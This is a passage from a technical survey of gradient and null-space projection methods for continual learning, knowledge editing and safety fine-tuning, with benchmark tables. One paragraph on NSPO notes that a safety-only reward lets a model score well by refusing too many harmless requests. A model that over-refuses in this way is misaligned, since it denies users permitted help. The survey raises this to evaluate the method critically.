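In *LOKI*, Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) use the null space of $W$ itself, which does not require a sample. They report that computing AlphaEdit's statistics for Llama 3 8B took about 56 hours on one A100 processor. The second feed-forward matrix in this model has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so at least 10,240 input directions have no effect on its output. LOKI confines its gradient steps to those directions. It also chooses which layers to edit for each fact, picking those whose activations depend strongly on the model's final output and weakly on its input.

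The justification is that gradient descent builds $W$ out of the layer's training inputs, as in the derivation of GPM. Eskandar and colleagues prove that any direction orthogonal to every training input must lie in the null space of $W$. They then assume that the layer's inputs are about the same after training as during it, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. The argument also holds only if the random starting weights have no component in those orthogonal directions.

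LOKI shares a more serious weakness with OSFT and OPLoRA. Changing $W$ along its null space is safe only if old inputs have little or no component there. Real inputs usually have some component in every direction, so much of LOKI's null space is probably in use.

LOKI improved average performance over earlier editors by up to 14 percent. That figure is for the whole method, including its choice of layers. The time saved is limited, because Kwon and colleagues needed only about two hours per model to generate their sample and 15 minutes to compute the covariance.

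### How AlphaEdit leaks

AlphaEdit doesn't fully protect even the facts in its sample. With 100,000 keys in 14,336 dimensions, the covariance usually has full rank, so every eigenvalue is above zero and the exact null space contains only the zero vector. The eigenvalue cut-off creates an approximate null space, so $PK_0$ is small but not zero.

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measure the resulting leakage as the total change in the protected values:

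$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|_F.$$

An update of length one along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $c$ has a leakage of $\sqrt{c}$. At AlphaEdit's eigenvalue cut-off of 0.01, the leakage is 0.1, and a hundred such updates in the same direction would add up to 10. Over 2,000 edits on Llama 3, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which has no null-space constraint but penalises changes to old values. AlphaEdit drops that penalty, the only term that would have limited its leakage.

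BetaEdit makes two repairs. It puts the penalty back, with a weight $\lambda_1$, so that an edit avoids the free directions that old keys use most. It also extends the null space to cover earlier edits. Before edit $t$, the protected covariance is

$$C_t = \lambda_1K_0K_0^\top + \sum_{i<t}K_iK_i^\top,$$

and the update is

$$\Delta_t = R_tK_t^\top P_t\,\bigl(\lambda_2I + (K_tK_t^\top + C_t)P_t\bigr)^{-1},$$

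where $\lambda_2$ keeps the inversion stable. $P_t$ projects onto the eigenvectors of $C_t$ with eigenvalues below 0.02. Recomputing it is expensive, so BetaEdit does this only once every 1,000 edits.

Protecting earlier edits also helps preserve the model's general ability. Edits with similar keys tend to push the weights in the same direction, so their effects accumulate. Penalising movement along earlier keys reduces this accumulation. Liu and colleagues prove that for MEMIT-style edits the penalty reduces the total weight change, provided that no two updates point in opposing directions.

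They tested the editors on Llama 3 8B with CounterFact, making one edit at a time. Their scoring is stricter than Fang and colleagues' because the right answer must be the model's top prediction. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Edited facts after 300 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 | Other facts after 300 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 | 21.5 | 14.4 | 0 |
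| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 | 19.4 | 0 | 0 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 19.0 | 15.1 | 10.2 |

Only BetaEdit still worked after 10,000 edits, and it scored 57.4 percent on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. But its accuracy on other facts had fallen by more than half, from about 22 percent before editing. Both repairs were necessary on this model, since edit success after 10,000 edits was zero with either one alone. AlphaEdit did not collapse on GPT-J, where its edit success was still 82.6 percent after 10,000 edits, compared with 86.0 percent for BetaEdit.

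AlphaEdit did better in its original tests, where leakage had far fewer chances to accumulate than in the test where it scored zero after 5,000 edits. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, so they changed each matrix only 20 times.

### Merging edits after the projection

Leakage can be much larger if another operation follows the projection, as with Adam and GPM. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) studies organisations that edit copies of one model separately and then merge the results. Each update $D_iP$ has no effect on the old keys because $PK_0=0$, but a standard merging rule multiplies it on the right by another matrix $M_i$, and $D_iPM_iK_0$ need not be zero.

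When ten organisations split 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and merged their updates, up to 14 percent of the merged update lay outside the null space. Edit success was 79.7 percent, compared with 97.1 percent when one party made all the edits, and accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 64.4 to 60.2 percent. Merging the updates with weights that account for the projection restored accuracy on neighbouring facts to the single-party level and recovered most of the lost edit success.

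### Edits that share a token

All these results depend on where in the prompt the editor takes the key. CounterFact and ZsRE mostly have a different subject for each edit, so keys taken at the subject differ too. Liu and colleagues tried taking the key at the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". After 300 edits on Llama 3, success was 54.7 percent, compared with 96.8 percent for keys taken at the subject. After 2,000 edits, it was zero, compared with 95.6 percent.

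This happens because many edits now have nearly the same key but need different values. No matrix can map one key to two values, so protecting the first edit blocks the second. Several edits about one person or place cause the same conflict, as do long statements with more than one subject. Corrections in practice often involve such edits, so the benchmarks probably overstate how many edits a model can take.

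### Shrinking the null space after each edit

AlphaEdit computes its projection once, so later edits can move the weights along directions that earlier edits used. Only the penalty on $\Delta PK_p$ discourages this. As edits accumulate, that penalty grows and makes new facts harder to fit.

Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, update the projection instead, much as GPM adds directions after each task. After an edit with keys $K_t$, the main directions of $P_{t-1}K_t$ become the columns of $Q_t$, and EvoEdit removes them from the free subspace:

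$$P_t = P_{t-1} - Q_tQ_t^\top.$$

This takes less compute than recomputing the null space from a full covariance matrix. On Llama 3 8B, 500 single edits took 662 seconds with EvoEdit and 1,314 with AlphaEdit.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether a model retained its first 100 edits after 2,000 edits. Its accuracy on those 100 fell by 53 percent with AlphaEdit and 2 percent with EvoEdit. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, edit success was 98.3 percent with EvoEdit and 66.8 percent with AlphaEdit, and accuracy on neighbouring facts was 63.9 percent with EvoEdit and 51.8 percent with AlphaEdit.

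BetaEdit's ablation seems to contradict this, because adjusting the null space without the leakage penalty still led to collapse on the same model family. The number of updates may again explain the difference. EvoEdit updated each matrix 100 times and adjusted the projection after every update, while the ablation made 10,000 updates and adjusted the projection only every 1,000. EvoEdit also starts from AlphaEdit's approximate null space, so it has the same original leak, which would probably cause problems over enough separate edits.

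Protecting each edit also leaves less room for later ones. A new key can remove one free direction from each edited layer, so 10,000 edits with distinct keys could use up to 10,000 of the layer's 14,336 input dimensions in Llama 3 8B. The Wikipedia sample already occupies some of those 14,336 dimensions.

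## How quickly protection uses up a network's capacity

Projection keeps old behaviour fixed by taking directions away from later training, so part of its cost is a matter of counting. A layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs has $mn$ weights. If an update must leave the outputs unchanged along $k$ input directions, each of its $m$ rows has to be perpendicular to all $k$ of them. The update then has

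$$m(n-k) = mn\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

free dimensions, so protecting a quarter of the input directions removes a quarter of the layer's adjustable weights.

The same limit applies to orthogonal adapters. A layer of width 4,096 has room for $4096/16=256$ mutually orthogonal subspaces of rank 16, so a 257th adapter would have to overlap with earlier ones. Even 256 may not be enough, because many tasks take up far more than 16 directions, and a new task may need directions that earlier tasks have taken.

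### A free direction can be useless

Suppose the three-weight model, with weights $(1,1,0)$, must keep its outputs on both $a=(1,1,0)$ and $c=(0,1,-1)$. Those outputs are 2 and 1. The new input is again $b=(1,0,1)$, with target 3. Since $b=a-c$,

$$w\cdot b = w\cdot a - w\cdot c = 2-1 = 1,$$

and no permitted update can change this. The direction $(1,-1,-1)$ is still free, but it is perpendicular to $b$, so moving the weights along it has no effect on the output for $b$. An input along $(1,-1,-1)$ would be as easy to learn as if nothing were protected.

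For a single new input $x$, the projected gradient keeps a fraction $\|Px\|^2/\|x\|^2$ of the first-order progress, where $P$ projects onto the free directions. In this example, the fraction is 0 for $b$ and 1 for $(1,-1,-1)$. The average over random inputs is $1-k/n$, which is one third here, but inputs from a related task may lie mostly inside the protected subspace.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *TRGP*, give an extreme case in which the new task has the same images and labels as the old one, but every input is multiplied by −1. The new inputs span the same subspace, so the projected gradient is zero and the network learns nothing, although flipping the sign of the first layer's weights would solve the task. Overlap does no harm if the network's old outputs are also correct for the new task. In the three-weight model, for example, a target of 1 for $b$ would have required no learning.

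### How full gradient projection memory became

Saha and colleagues reported the size of the gradient projection memory (GPM) as a fraction of its maximum. At the maximum, the memory would hold every input direction of every layer, which would stop all learning in the protected layers.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Memory filled | Energy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted digits | 10 | 69% | 0.95 in the first layer, 0.99 in the others |
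| CIFAR-100 photographs | 10 | about 55% | 0.970, rising to 0.997 |
| miniImageNet photographs | 20 | 76% | 0.985, rising to 0.991 |
| Five different datasets | 5 | 78% | 0.965 |

The last two rows show the effect of task similarity. Both experiments used nearly the same network, and the five-dataset run had the looser threshold, which should have filled the memory more slowly. But it filled more of the memory in five tasks than miniImageNet did in 20. The miniImageNet tasks are all groups of ordinary photographs and share many input directions, whereas the five datasets range from photographs of objects and house numbers to clothing and printed letters. Dissimilar tasks therefore fill the memory sooner, but projection initially removes less of their gradients, so the network can learn them more freely.

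A threshold close to 1 uses up capacity quickly because the last few percent of the energy is usually spread over many weak directions. In the earlier example with squared singular values of 60, 30, 8 and 2, GPM protects two directions at a threshold of 0.90, three at 0.95 and all four at 0.99. The same effect probably appears in the CIFAR-100 run, where the number of new directions in the third convolutional layer fell from 197 on the first task to 14 on the seventh, then rose to 34 on the ninth as the threshold approached 1.

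These totals are averages over layers that fill at very different rates. In the digit network, GPM had stored all 100 of the second layer's input directions by the end of the sixth task. That layer could not change during the last four tasks, which the network learned with only the first and output layers. It still averaged 93.9 percent accuracy at the end, so a network can keep learning after one layer is full. After ten CIFAR-100 tasks, the third convolutional layer was 92 percent full and the last hidden layer only 49 percent.

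That 49 percent may be too low. Saha and colleagues sampled 125 images per CIFAR-100 task, so a fully connected layer could gain at most 125 directions from each task. The last hidden layer gained between 93 and 113 per task, with no sign of a decline over later tasks. A larger sample might have filled the layer faster.

GPM also uses up capacity faster than orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), though it forgot far less. With 200 stored gradients per task, OGD would need about 448 tasks to use up the 89,610 dimensions of its digit network. In almost the same network, GPM's first task took 16 percent of the dimensions, and ten tasks took 73 percent.

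The five-dataset run ended with 91.2 percent accuracy, close to the 91.5 percent for joint training, so a memory that is 78 percent full doesn't imply poor results on the tasks that filled it. Later tasks have less room to learn, though, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the network would limit GPM on sequences of hundreds of such tasks.

### Ten thousand edits with AlphaEdit

Fact editing allows much longer sequences, and Suresh and Hariharan (2026) attribute a collapse after thousands of edits to saturation. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, they ran the original AlphaEdit code and closely matched its published success rates after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000 edits on four models. The table gives percentages on CounterFact, scored as before by which of two answers has the higher probability under the model.

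| Model | Edits | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | 2,000 | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |
| | 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| | 10,000 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 11.2 | 13.6 | 87.1 |
| | 2,000 | 97.5 | 90.9 | 66.5 |
| | 5,000 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 46.7 |
| | 10,000 | 47.5 | 47.1 | 44.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 0 | 22.1 | 24.5 | 78.1 |
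| | 2,000 | 99.5 | 94.6 | 66.1 |
| | 5,000 | 49.2 | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| | 10,000 | 48.5 | 48.7 | 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 0 | 15.7 | 18.1 | 83.4 |
| | 2,000 | 99.8 | 96.1 | 75.7 |
| | 5,000 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 51.4 |
| | 10,000 | 97.8 | 89.7 | 62.2 |

All four models fell to 48 or 49 percent success at 5,000 edits. By 10,000, GPT-J had almost fully recovered and Llama 3 8B had partly recovered. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the shared drop may reflect saturation of the null space and that the recovery could be an artefact of the evaluation.

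The drop at 5,000 looks like general damage or a faulty measurement, not saturation. An editor with no capacity left fails to write new facts, but it should leave earlier edits and neighbouring facts intact. Here every score went to about 50 percent, the result expected from choosing randomly between the two answers, and the models' generated text became much more repetitive.

The models also differ so much in width that they are unlikely to all run out of room between 2,000 and 5,000 edits. The key vectors in the edited layers have 6,400 entries in GPT2-XL, 8,192 in Llama 3.2 3B, 14,336 in Llama 3 8B and 16,384 in GPT-J. EvoEdit uses up room faster than AlphaEdit, yet it still worked well after 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B.

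The case for saturation is stronger at 10,000 edits. The two models that did not recover are the only two whose keys have fewer than 10,000 entries, so 10,000 distinct edits could have used up every available direction. But those models are also older or smaller, which may make them more fragile, and four models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Liu and colleagues found that leakage grew as AlphaEdit edited Llama 3, which is consistent with the damage to general ability. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU fell gradually from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over 10,000 edits. Its reading comprehension dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, as did its score on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe. Leakage does not easily explain the recovery, though, because the accumulated errors would have to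 cancel out.

The 5,000-edit scores are doubtful. Suresh and Hariharan measured general ability every 1,000 edits, and GPT-J's declined only gradually, which would be surprising if the model had lost all its factual knowledge at 5,000 edits. But the 10,000-edit result for Llama 3 8B is close to what Lyu and colleagues found for AlphaEdit in their EvoEdit experiments.

An artefact at 5,000 edits would explain all of this, but nobody has identified one. Suresh and Hariharan did find a fault in the code for generating text, which mishandles batches containing prompts of different lengths. This fault affects the fluency and consistency scores but cannot change success rates, which are calculated directly from the model's probabilities. Replacing the code improved the text from unedited models, but the text from edited models was still incoherent.

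Two other models failed after only 2,000 edits, which shows that a score near 50 percent can be unrelated to the number of edits. Gemma 2 2B reached 45 percent success on CounterFact and 0.4 percent on ZsRE. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is an extra normalisation step after each feed-forward layer, which rescales the change that AlphaEdit computes. They attribute the failure of Phi-3 to its merged weight matrices, which may lead AlphaEdit to take the key from the wrong place. But Phi-3 scored 46 percent before any editing, when a working model should strongly prefer the true answers, so a fault in the test set-up seems at least as likely. By contrast, Qwen2.5-3B reached 99.8 percent success, and its score on neighbouring facts fell from 84.0 to 80.0 percent.

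A better test of saturation would score early and late edits separately. If the null space were full, late edits would fail while early ones stayed accurate. In Lyu and colleagues' test, AlphaEdit lost much of its accuracy on its first 100 edits, which suggests interference rather than a full null space.

### Shrinking updates instead of blocking them

A network can lose plasticity long before it saturates, because every protected direction removes part of the new gradient. Saha and Roy showed this for GPM with a method called scaled gradient projection (SGP). GPM protects its strongest and weakest stored directions equally. SGP gives each one an importance between 0 and 1,

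$$\lambda_i = \frac{(\alpha+1)\,\sigma_i}{\alpha\,\sigma_i+\sigma_{\max}},$$

and removes only that fraction of the gradient along it:

$$G' = G - GM\Lambda M^\top,$$

where $\Lambda$ has the importances on its diagonal. The strongest direction always has $\lambda=1$. A large $\alpha$ pushes the others towards 1 as well, so that SGP turns into GPM.

In the earlier example, GPM stored three directions with squared singular values of 60, 30 and 8. With $\alpha=1$, their importances are 1, 0.83 and 0.53, so almost half of the gradient along the weakest direction gets through. With $\alpha=10$, the importances are 1, 0.96 and 0.86.

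After each task, SGP adds the new importances to the old ones, capping each sum at 1, so directions that many tasks use eventually become fully blocked. After 20 tasks, SGP had fully blocked about 37 percent of the stored directions in the last hidden layer of one network and 18 percent in another, whereas GPM would have blocked all of them.

Compared with GPM, SGP raised final accuracy from 72.5 to 76.1 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 60.4 to 62.8 percent on miniImageNet, with about one point of forgetting. Its accuracy on each task right after training on that task was four to five points higher than GPM's. That gap measures how much GPM's strict rule limited new learning, even though GPM's memory never filled up on these benchmarks. On a sequence of six Atari games, SGP earned 12 percent more total reward than GPM, which fell well behind on the fifth game.

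What SGP gives up is any fixed limit on how far the weights can move. Scaling a gradient by $1-\lambda$ slows movement along a direction, but it doesn't change where the movement ends. If the new loss has curvature $h$ along that direction, the remaining distance to its minimum after $N$ steps is proportional to

$$\bigl(1-\eta\,(1-\lambda)\,h\bigr)^N,$$

which goes to zero for any $\lambda$ below 1 and a small enough step size $\eta$. With $\lambda=0.86$ the weights take about seven times as many steps to get there. Old behaviour along these directions is therefore safer after a short training run than after a long one.

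### Reusing old weights for a new task

TRGP, which Lin and colleagues introduced alongside their example of flipped inputs, handles overlap differently. It keeps the shared weights under GPM's full protection and adds a separate way of combining them for the new task.

For each layer, TRGP measures how much of the new task's gradient lies in the subspace of each old task. The one or two old tasks with the largest share, if it is above a threshold, form the layer's trust region. Let the columns of $B_j$ span the inputs of an old task $j$ in that region. The new task then uses the effective weights

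$$W_{\text{eff}} = W + \sum_j \bigl(WB_jQ_jB_j^\top - WB_jB_j^\top\bigr),$$

where $Q_j$ is a small square matrix that TRGP trains for this task only. The formula takes out the part of the weights that acts on the old task's inputs and puts back a transformed copy.

In the three-weight model, treat $a$ and $c$ as the inputs of a single old task, and let $B$ span their protected plane. The weights $(1,1,0)$ lie in this plane, so setting $Q=3I$ makes the effective weights $(3,3,0)$. The output on $b$ is then 3, as required. The old task still uses the stored weights, which remain $(1,1,0)$. With flipped inputs, $Q=-I$ solves the new task in the same way.

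The shared weights keep their protection, but the network now computes a different function for each task, so it needs a task label to select the right one. In the example, the effective weights $(3,3,0)$ give 6 on the old input $a$ instead of 2. TRGP therefore doesn't suit a language model that must answer any prompt without a task label. It also stores extra matrices for every task.

Lin and colleagues reported that TRGP beat GPM on four benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 (74.5 to 72.5 percent) and the five datasets (93.6 to 91.2 percent). TRGP also scored 96.3 percent on permuted digits, compared with 93.9 percent for GPM. The permuted-digits comparison probably favours TRGP, because GPM reached its score without knowing which task each image came from.

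Apolinario, Choudhary and Roy (2024), in *CODE-CL*, combined a soft projection with task-specific reuse. Their projection uses a conceptor, a matrix $C$ with the same directions as the SVD of the old inputs but with every strength squeezed between 0 and 1:

$$s_i = \frac{e_i}{e_i+\alpha^{-2}}, \qquad G' = G\,(I-C),$$

where $e_i$ is the average squared component of the old inputs along direction $i$. This has the same form as the approximate projection in orthogonal weights modification (OWM). The setting $\alpha$, called the aperture, decides how strong an input direction must be to count. With $\alpha=6$, a direction with $e_i=1/36$ loses half of its gradient. As the aperture grows, $C$ approaches the identity matrix, and the network stops forgetting but also stops learning.

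The average of a conceptor's $s_i$ also measures how full a layer is, on a scale from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). In ordinary projection, every $s_i$ is either 0 or 1, so the three-weight model with two protected directions has an average of 2/3.

Before each new task, CODE-CL computes a conceptor for the new inputs and finds its intersection with the stored one. If the overlap is large enough, CODE-CL adds a small trainable matrix for the new task that recombines the old weights along the 80 most important shared directions. TRGP reuses an old task's entire subspace, while CODE-CL selects individual directions. Both methods require the task's identity at test time.

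Apolinario and colleagues ran all four methods themselves. The table gives average accuracy and BWT, in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: BWT | miniImageNet: accuracy | miniImageNet: BWT | Five datasets: accuracy | Five datasets: BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 72.1 | −0.2 | 66.3 | −0.9 | 90.7 | −1.0 |
| TRGP | 75.2 | −0.1 | 65.1 | −0.5 | 92.8 | −0.1 |
| SGP | 75.7 | −1.4 | 68.5 | −2.0 | 90.4 | −1.6 |
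| CODE-CL | 77.2 | −1.1 | 71.2 | −1.1 | 93.5 | −0.1 |

CODE-CL had the highest accuracy throughout. SGP did no better than GPM on the five dissimilar datasets, where reducing the protection increased forgetting and barely improved learning. TRGP's advantage disappeared on miniImageNet, although Lin and colleagues had found an advantage there with much shorter training.

Apolinario and colleagues report that CODE-CL even beats joint training on miniImageNet, where joint training scores 69.5 percent, and they credit this to knowledge carried over from earlier tasks. But they took the joint-training figure from Saha and colleagues, who trained for 10 passes over each task, while their own experiment allowed up to 100. GPM scored six points higher in this experiment than in its original result, so a joint model trained on the longer schedule might well have beaten CODE-CL.

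They also ran the methods on an existing benchmark of seven CIFAR-100 tasks in which some classes appear twice, to see whether CODE-CL benefits from overlap. It was 6.0 points more accurate than GPM on newly learned tasks, compared with 3.9 points on the standard sequence. The advantages of SGP and TRGP over GPM hardly changed. This is decent evidence for choosing shared directions one by one.

### Letting each task take only what it needs

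Orthogonal LoRA normally gives every task an adapter of the same rank, so an easy task takes as much room as a hard one. Wan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Adaptive Adapter Tuning in Orthogonal Subspaces for Continual Learning in LLMs*, let training decide the size. Their method, OA-Adapter, puts an adjustable gate on each of the adapter's internal dimensions:

$$y = x + W_2\,\Gamma\,W_1x, \qquad \gamma_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\max(|g_i|-\tau,\,0).$$

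The $\gamma_i$ are the diagonal entries of $\Gamma$. A dimension switches off when $|g_i|$ falls below the threshold $\tau$. Training also adjusts $\tau$, so a dimension that has switched off can switch back on. As in O-LoRA, a penalty discourages overlap between the new adapter's output directions and those of earlier adapters, but here the penalty excludes dimensions that ended up switched off, so later tasks can use their directions.

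On the standard benchmark with T5-large, adapters with room for 16 dimensions kept an average of 9.95. At that rate, a layer of width 4,096 would hold about 411 orthogonal adapters instead of 256. Average accuracy was 76.0 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for O-LoRA. On the 15-task sequences, it was 69.2 percent, compared with 68.7 percent for O-LoRA, which was ahead in one of the three task orders. These accuracy differences are small, and the main gain is that the adapters use fewer dimensions.

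Wan and colleagues report that OA-Adapter used 46.6 to 58.5 percent fewer parameters than O-LoRA. Only part of this saving comes from the adaptive budget. Based on their figures, OA-Adapter would have about a third fewer parameters than O-LoRA even with every dimension switched on. Switching dimensions off cut that full size by a further 38 percent when the limit was 16, but only 20 percent when the limit was 4.

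The first task in a sequence used noticeably fewer dimensions than later ones. Wan and colleagues think this is because training on the first task could reuse what was learned in pretraining, while training on later tasks also had to work around earlier adapters. If so, each new task uses more dimensions as the space fills, and dividing the width by the average number of dimensions per task gives too high an estimate of how many tasks will fit.

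OA-Adapter provides at least as much protection as O-LoRA, but its penalty has the same weaknesses. In one test sequence, accuracy on an old task still dropped by 14 percent with the penalty, compared with a fall almost to zero without it.

### Networks that lose plasticity without any protection

A network may also learn poorly after long training for reasons unrelated to a protected subspace. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) studied this loss of plasticity in language models whose weights could all change during training.

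They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on eight languages in turn. Each language got 5 billion tokens before the next began, and the cycle then repeated up to 48 times. After every cycle they made a copy of the model, trained it on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its error fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model.

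At first, most models got better at learning Vietnamese as they saw more of the other languages. Eventually all of them got worse. The decline began right after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. The number of training blocks before it began, $T$, grew with the number of parameters $P$ roughly as

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}.$$

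Doubling a model's size therefore lets it train on about 1.8 times as many blocks before it declines. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts that the decline begins after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but that size is well beyond those tested, and the curve fit two of the eight models poorly. The changes were also small, with the largest model improving by only about 1.5 percent before it began to decline.

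Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so switching between languages was not the cause, or at least not the only one. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found more inactive units, larger weights and attention heads that distributed attention too evenly or too narrowly, but none of these tracked the decline in every model.

Saturation and loss of plasticity can look the same, since in both cases the network learns new data poorly. To tell them apart, one can train a copy on the new task with the projection switched off. If the copy learns well, the protected subspace was limiting learning, and a looser threshold or one of the relaxations above should help. If it still learns poorly, freeing directions won't be enough.

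A protected network that trains for long enough could have both problems, and the usual remedies for plasticity loss are then harder to apply. Resetting inactive units or using stronger weight decay changes the weights directly, so it can alter old outputs unless those changes are also projected.

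## Protecting safety training or general ability during fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it on example answers or human preferences. This safety training can damage the model's other abilities, which is called the alignment tax. Fine-tuning the model later for an unrelated task can also damage the safety training, so that a model that refused reliably may stop doing so. Projection can help in both cases. To preserve general ability, developers compute the protected subspace from general examples and make the safety updates orthogonal to it. If they want to preserve safety training instead, they compute the subspace from harmful prompts or examples of safe answers, and constrain the updates from later fine-tuning in the same way.

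### Removing two directions from the safety gradient

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect general ability with a method called OGPSA. It uses a few small reference datasets, each covering one kind of ability. The main version has two, for helpfulness and truthfulness, with 200 examples each. During safety training, OGPSA works as follows:

1. Every few steps, compute the gradient of the loss on a batch from each reference dataset, at the current weights.
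2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ with the Gram-Schmidt procedure.
3. Compute the gradient $g$ of the safety loss and take a step along
$$\tilde g = g - (g\cdot u_1)\,u_1 - (g\cdot u_2)\,u_2.$$

OGPSA refreshes its gradients as A-GEM does, but it always projects, so it also discards any part of a safety update that would have improved the protected abilities. Its protection of those abilities is guaranteed only to first order and only for the average loss on each reference dataset, so individual answers can still change.

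Sun and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, first to imitate good answers and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Scores in the table are percentages. StrongREJECT measures resistance to harmful requests.

| Model and method | StrongREJECT | Following instructions | Short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
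| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| Safety training alone | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
| With 10,000 general examples mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 |
| With OGPSA | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 56.6 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| Safety training alone | 99.9 | 43.3 | 0.3 |
| With 10,000 general examples mixed in | 75.7 | 59.2 | 4.1 |
| With OGPSA | 94.5 | 57.7 | 3.3 |

On Qwen, OGPSA recovered almost all the lost ability to follow instructions without weakening safety. On Llama, it recovered 60 percent of the loss, and the score on another safety test fell from 59.4 to 45.8. Mixing in general data, a form of replay, made the safety training less effective on both models, though a smaller share of general data might have worked better.

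Two random directions in a model with seven billion weights would contain almost none of the safety gradient, so the benefit of OGPSA must depend on which two directions it removes. An ablation with DPO alone on Qwen supports this. When Sun and colleagues computed the directions once and never refreshed them, the model answered 1.5 percent of the factual questions, about the same as with no protection. Refreshing them every five steps raised this to 3.4 percent.

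The choice of reference data also matters. The factual score was 1.9 percent with the helpfulness gradient alone and 3.2 percent with the truthfulness gradient alone. Two directions evidently can't represent general ability as a whole, since after the full sequence of safety training on Qwen, the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, was 70.6 percent with OGPSA and 72.1 percent without it.

### Null-space projection in reinforcement learning

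*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSPO, a method for protecting general ability during reinforcement learning for safety. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a safety classifier scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. This kind of training usually penalizes the model for moving far from its original predictions. NSPO replaces the penalty with a projection.

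NSPO runs 1,000 examples of everyday instructions, maths and code through the model. It uses each layer's inputs to build an approximate null space, as AlphaEdit does for facts but with an eigenvalue cut-off of 0.0005, and projects the safety gradient onto that space. This protects much more than OGPSA does, because it is meant to preserve all of each layer's outputs on the reference inputs, not just an average loss. The projection comes before the optimiser's step, so Adam, for example, could still move the update partly outside the null space.

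Niu and colleagues trained two models on 11,000 safety prompts. The first two rows of the table show the percentage of harmful prompts that led to a harmful answer. The other rows show accuracy, except for AlpacaEval, which shows the percentage of comparisons won.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, before | After NSPO | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful answers) | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
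| SORRY-Bench (harmful answers) | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| School maths | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| AlpacaEval (helpful answers) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning helps explain these strong results. Without the penalty or projection, the models became safe but lost a lot of general ability. The usual penalty preserved ability but made the safety training less effective. NSPO avoided both problems, and its steps took 21 to 22 percent less time than steps with the penalty.

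Two features of the tests favour NSPO. The school maths problems come from the same collection as the maths examples that define the null space, so that score is weak evidence of abilities outside the sample. The classifier rewards only safety, so a model can score well by refusing too many requests. AlpacaEval would reveal a model that refused everything, but none of the 14 benchmarks specifically tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

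Niu and colleagues also saw the trade-off between stability and plasticity. When they increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 general examples, the models kept more ability but became less safe, because the null space shrank and left fewer directions available for safety training.

### Adding a signal to the activations

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's activations while it writes its answer, without changing its weights. It trains a small network to predict how highly a reward model will rate the finished answer. At each token, it uses gradient ascent to find a signal $u$ that raises this prediction. To protect general knowledge, it collects the final activations on neutral prompts, takes their main directions as the columns of $U$, and adds only $Pu$ to the activations, where $P=I-UU^\top$.

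On a set of mixed harmful and harmless prompts, the average reward rose from 0.14 to 1.23 for Vicuna-7B and from 0.55 to 0.94 for Qwen-7B. The increase is partly expected, because the same reward model supplied the training signal and the final scores. Similarity to reference answers rose slightly on both models. The time to process 1,000 prompts rose from 51 to 124 minutes with the smallest batch size, but only from 10.6 to 12.4 minutes with the largest.

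Dang and colleagues argue that the projection preserves responses to neutral prompts in theory, but the null-space guarantee doesn't carry over from weights to activations. An update $\Delta W$ has no effect on an input $x$ if its rows are perpendicular to $x$. A signal added to the activation $o$ gives

$$W(o+Pu) = Wo + WPu,$$

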